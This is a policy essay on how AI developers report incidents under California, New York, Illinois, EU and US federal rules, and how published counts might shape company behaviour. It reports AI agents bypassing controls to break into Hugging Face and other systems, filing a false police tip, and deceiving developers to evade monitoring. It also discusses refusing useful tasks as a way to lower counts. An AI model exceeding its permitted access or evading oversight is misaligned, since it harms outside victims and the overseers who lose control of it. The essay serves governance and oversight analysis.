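A company that searches its own records and publishes what it finds gets a higher incident count. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* lists a spying campaign that used Claude, which Anthropic had identified, and a break-in during one of the tests that Anthropic disclosed on July 30. A company that never looked for such cases would have neither listed unless a victim or a researcher discovered them. Similarly, the airports with good wildlife programs reported the most bird strikes.

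Anthropic's count could be high because it searches thoroughly, because its models misbehave often, or both, so its models aren't necessarily safer than others. To find out, someone would have to search several companies' transcripts in the same way.

Even then, the choice of denominator would matter. Anthropic's four incidents in 481 million transcripts seem like a tiny rate, but the first stage of the search flagged only 9.2 million of those transcripts for closer review. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had deliberately given those agents internet access, so its figure is more informative about what agents do when they have the opportunity, while Anthropic's is more informative about how often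 serious cases occurred across its testing and training.

It is also unclear what counts as one incident. The visa applications could be one incident or 20. Lemieux and Abouzeid count a single violation by a coordinated group of agents once. By their definition, a joint attack by about 700 OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, another AI company, is one incident, and so is one false police tip.

There seems to be no study yet of whether AI companies disclosed more or less after October 2026. After its first disclosure, Anthropic published further reports on September 9 and October 9 and said it was trying to publish such reports more often. But all three reports came within about ten weeks, before the police and the White House had responded to the last one.

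In a later SEC filing, the company warned investors that its public statements on AI safety and regulation could bring more government scrutiny, including visa action against its staff (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*). The warning was about its policy positions rather than its incident reports, but a company with that worry has some reason to publish less. The White House mandate, by contrast, may lead companies to publish incidents that they now have to report to the government anyway, which will make voluntary disclosure harder to study.

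## Incident laws that name AI developers or keep them anonymous

As of December 2026, AI developers in the United States and Europe must report some incidents to governments. Except for self-driving cars, none of the main reporting rules will produce an official count of incidents by company. California, New York and Illinois will release only anonymized information. In the European Union (EU), developers report to regulators, while the US federal government has told companies to inform the public themselves.

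### What the state laws make public

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers developers of frontier models, defined as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. In its report to the office, the developer must explain why the event qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. If someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents.

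California's public records law does not apply to these reports, so journalists cannot use it to obtain them. From January 1, 2027, the office must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The office sends the report to the governor and the legislature, which is presumably how the public will get access to it.

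New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. *Reporting*, the act's section on incidents, published by the New York State Senate, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred or have good reason to believe so. These reports are also exempt from public records law, and the first anonymized yearly report is due in 2028. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million face fines of up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

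New York could still publish more, because the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* lets the office that runs the program consider further publication requirements, including for information about what happened after an incident. It is unclear whether the office could use this power to name companies, because the exemption protects the reports themselves.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also has a 72-hour deadline, a public records exemption and an anonymized yearly report, starting in 2029. But from 2028 large developers must pay for a yearly independent audit and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit under their own names. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its safety framework, which must cover how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The audit section does not specifically require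 auditors to check whether the company reported every incident. Readers will learn something about each company's procedures, but not how many incidents it had.

| | What developers report | Deadline | What the government releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incidents | 15 days | Anonymized yearly report from 2027 |
| New York | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Anonymized yearly report from 2028 |
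| Illinois | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Anonymized yearly report from 2029 |
| EU | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | No regular count by company |
| US federal government | Incidents involving their models | Immediately | No regular count by company |

Removing developers' names may not keep them anonymous. Few companies train models this large, so if a state report mentioned a break-in at another AI company in the summer of 2026, people in the industry would know which developer it meant. To prevent that, officials might have to describe incidents so vaguely that other developers could learn little from them.

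### The Hugging Face breach under three definitions

In July 2026 OpenAI said that its agents had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The company later published a technical report and let METR investigate. The breach may appear in one government's official count of incidents but not in another's.

The three state laws use essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident, according to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*. The Illinois version covers four kinds of event:

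- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and a person dies or is hurt as a result.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is hurt.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. Such a risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out this behavior do not count.

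California officials said the breach did not meet their threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. The breach injured nobody, which rules out the first two kinds of incident, and it was far from a catastrophe, which rules out the third. The fourth kind requires no injury, but someone has to judge whether the agents deceived OpenAI and how much more dangerous the episode showed them to be.

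Fischer and Presta wrote on November 30 that no AI breakout had clearly met the states' definition of an incident. California's first yearly report might therefore list no incidents, even though AI agents broke into several organizations in 2026.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, which enforces the rules for these models. OpenAI notified the office of the Hugging Face breach, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta point out that the breach caused no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but the guidance is not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the act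 covered the breach but may not cover future ones.

A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI did not file a formal report about another security incident, known as "RubyGems" (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*), but the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. A count of formal reports would omit RubyGems, so OpenAI would look better for not having filed one.

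The AI Office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their summer incidents because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Euronews reporting summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

The US government's definition is much broader. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), released in October, lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise human oversight or the limits its operator set. An incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. The Hugging Face breach almost certainly qualifies. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI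 Governance*, thinks the visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted look like a control incident too.

Under these definitions, the same breach adds no incidents to OpenAI's count in California and one to its count in the EU. It would also add one to a federal count if such a count existed.

### Reporting to Washington

*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reports that in mid-September 2026 American developers had no general duty to disclose dangerous model behavior that had not yet caused concrete harm. Listed companies had to tell investors about cybersecurity incidents, but only those that investors would consider important.

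On October 9, after Anthropic's disclosures, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that immediate incident reporting was "not optional" for companies. It told Anthropic that it expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public", as Curi and colleagues report. This comes closer than any of the state laws to making a developer publish incidents under its own name. But the demand for public disclosure was directed only at Anthropic, and the statement specified no penalties.

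The task force then put Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, in charge of designing the reporting process. The last two of the ten voluntary practices are to notify the government and to share information publicly.

By mid-November the approach had softened. The task force advised federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage reporting, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on the news page of the software company Emergent. The advice could make companies less afraid of regulators, but it would not stop private lawsuits.

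### Arguments for and against publishing more

One argument for compulsory publication is that companies have been slow to disclose incidents when the choice was theirs. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it, and Google told the public almost two months later, when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. Fischer and Presta see both cases as signs of a gap in regulation. A yearly count would have put the incidents on record, but the victims would have found out sooner only if the law had set a short deadline.

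GovAI wants governments to require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, and trials of safe harbors, which would legally protect companies that report early and candidly. Its seven recommendations don't include publishing incident counts by company.

Naming developers in published near-miss reports could discourage the reporting that GovAI wants to increase. A near miss usually leaves no victim to complain, so a developer could lower its published count by no longer looking for near misses, and it would seldom be caught. Governments could avoid this by collecting near-miss reports confidentially and naming companies only for incidents that affected outsiders.

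*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and 11 others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, focuses more on what governments learn. Under its approach, which comes from the earlier California Report on Frontier AI Policy, companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and public bodies check their claims. Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors want California to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. This priority is sensible because a published count is of little use if nobody has checked it. One author has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at the California office that receives the incident reports.

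Hoefer supports incident reporting but shares McGregor's worry that candid reports could help people who sue the company. This is a better argument against publishing full reports than against publishing each company's incident count, because a plaintiff's lawyer would learn little from the count, especially if the incidents have already been in the news.

The FAA and Howell's team objected to comparing airlines or hospitals by their own reports, and their objections apply equally to AI developers' self-reported counts. Such counts would also miss incidents that no developer can see. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) call for independent reporting because people can now run capable models on their own computers. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.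 If someone released a worm like this, the model's developer might have nothing to report.

### Safer work and safer-looking work

No government has yet published a count of general AI incidents by developer, so any account of how companies would respond to one is a prediction. The predictions below are inferences from what hospitals, employers and car companies did, and from the wording of the new laws.

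Naming developers would probably make some of them work more safely, at least where they know what to fix. *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) attributes recent failures at AI companies to faulty test environments that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented. If that is right, companies could avoid many such incidents by restricting which websites an agent can reach and checking that the restriction works. Wisconsin hospitals also seem to have done best when a bad rating pointed to a specific problem.

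A government could encourage this by publishing the cause of each incident and whether the company had fixed it. It should also publish rates, such as incidents per million agent tasks with internet access, so that a company could not improve its figure just by losing customers. An outside body could check whether the work was safer by each year giving every developer's agents the same tasks. Developers could train their models to behave well on those tasks, so the tester would have to keep changing the tasks.

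### Narrower readings of "incident"

A developer that wants a lower count could also interpret the definition more narrowly. Self-driving car companies did not have to report takeovers they judged unnecessary for safety, and the state AI laws leave at least as much to the developer's judgment. A company could honestly conclude that its model had evaded monitoring without "materially" raising the risk of a catastrophe.

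Even the broad federal definition has an exception that companies could exploit. If an agent follows instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, its actions count as instructed, so they are not a control incident. The exception makes sense, because attacks require different safeguards than agents acting on their own do. But an agent may have read thousands of pages before it misbehaved, and when the cause is unclear, its developer could claim that one of them contained hidden instructions.

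One remedy is to make companies keep a list of the events they decided not to report, with reasons, and have auditors review a sample. Illinois could add this to its yearly audits. Another is to require reports of specific events that take little judgment to identify, as California did with hard braking by self-driving cars. For example, a company might have to report every time its agent entered an outside computer system without the owner's permission. This rule would cover the Hugging Face breach but not the false tip to the Philadelphia police, so it could only supplement a broader definition.

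### Less searching and more concealment

The easiest way to report fewer incidents is to look for fewer. The deadlines in the state laws do not prevent this, because they start only once the company has discovered an incident or has reason to believe that one has occurred. Anthropic took more than two months to find the false police tip but told the police within weeks of finding it, so a 72-hour deadline would have shortened only the last part of the delay. (The tip was also too minor to count under the state laws.)

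Governments could require developers to monitor their agents and keep the logs. The federal practices include monitoring, and GovAI wants rules on which data companies must preserve. A published count could also show whether the company, a victim or an outside researcher found each incident. Readers could then distinguish a company that found 20 incidents itself from one whose victims found all 20.

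Incidents that outsiders discover can also help estimate how many a company has not reported. Suppose researchers find ten incidents involving a company's agents, six of which the company had already reported. If those ten are typical, the company reports about 60 percent of its incidents, so if it has reported 30 in total, it has probably had about 50. Dolbeer checked bird strike reports against an engine manufacturer's records in a similar way. The estimate would be too low if researchers tended to find the same incidents as the company, and too high if they tended to find different ones. It would also work only if researchers could tell whose agents were responsible, and GovAI recommends more reliable ways to attribute agents to their developers.

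A company might also find an incident and hide it. Suppose that being named for an incident costs a developer $10 million in lost business, and a hidden incident has a 20 percent chance of coming out. If it does, the company bears the same $10 million loss and also pays a fine. Reporting is then cheaper on average only if

0.2 × (fine + $10 million) > $10 million

which means the fine has to exceed $40 million. With New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation, the chance of discovery would have to be above 91 percent.

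This calculation leaves out the damage that a cover-up itself does to a company, which in Cruise's case was probably much greater than the fines. It also doesn't describe New York's current law, which keeps reports confidential. A confidential report harms a company less than a public one, so the present fines may be large enough. If New York began to publish names, honest reporting would do companies more harm, and the state would need larger fines or better detection to keep them reporting.

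### Work that no count covers

Companies may also move dangerous work to places where incidents do not count. If a published tally included only products that customers use, a developer could keep its riskiest agents inside the company. The state laws partly prevent this, since their reporting forms cover internal use. But the laws exempt cases where a model deceives its developer in tests designed to bring out deception, so a company would have some reason to describe more of its work as testing.

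A developer could also lower its count by having someone else run the tests. Gemini hacked the three companies during an outside lab's test, and rules for counting incidents by developer would have to specify whether such an incident counts against Google or the lab. Counting incidents by model, regardless of who runs it or where, would make outsourcing less attractive. The federal definition already covers development, testing and use. Auditors would still need access to companies' internal logs to check that the count was complete.

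### Refusing useful but risky tasks

A developer might refuse useful work because a failure would count against it, much as a surgeon might turn away a frail patient. If its chatbot ended every conversation about suicide, the chatbot could not give dangerous advice and the developer's incident count would fall. But Mengesha estimates that most such conversations already go acceptably, so some people would lose a helpful answer. Similarly, a company that stopped testing whether its models could hack would have fewer accidents during tests and know less about how dangerous the models were.

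Dividing by the number of conversations or tasks would not solve this, because a company could still improve its rate by refusing the riskiest ones. Publishers would have to report separate rates for different kinds of work, so that hacking tests were not counted with spreadsheet help. They could also report how often each company's models refuse sensitive requests, and researchers could follow people whom a chatbot refused to help, as Dranove's team followed heart attack patients who did not have surgery.

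The publisher could also leave the most dangerous tests out of the public count if the company follows agreed safeguards and reports any accidents confidentially. New York did something similar when it stopped counting some angioplasty patients in shock. As with shock, the publisher would need to define the exception strictly, and to require approval before the test begins. Otherwise a company could claim after an accident that its agent had been taking part in a dangerous test.
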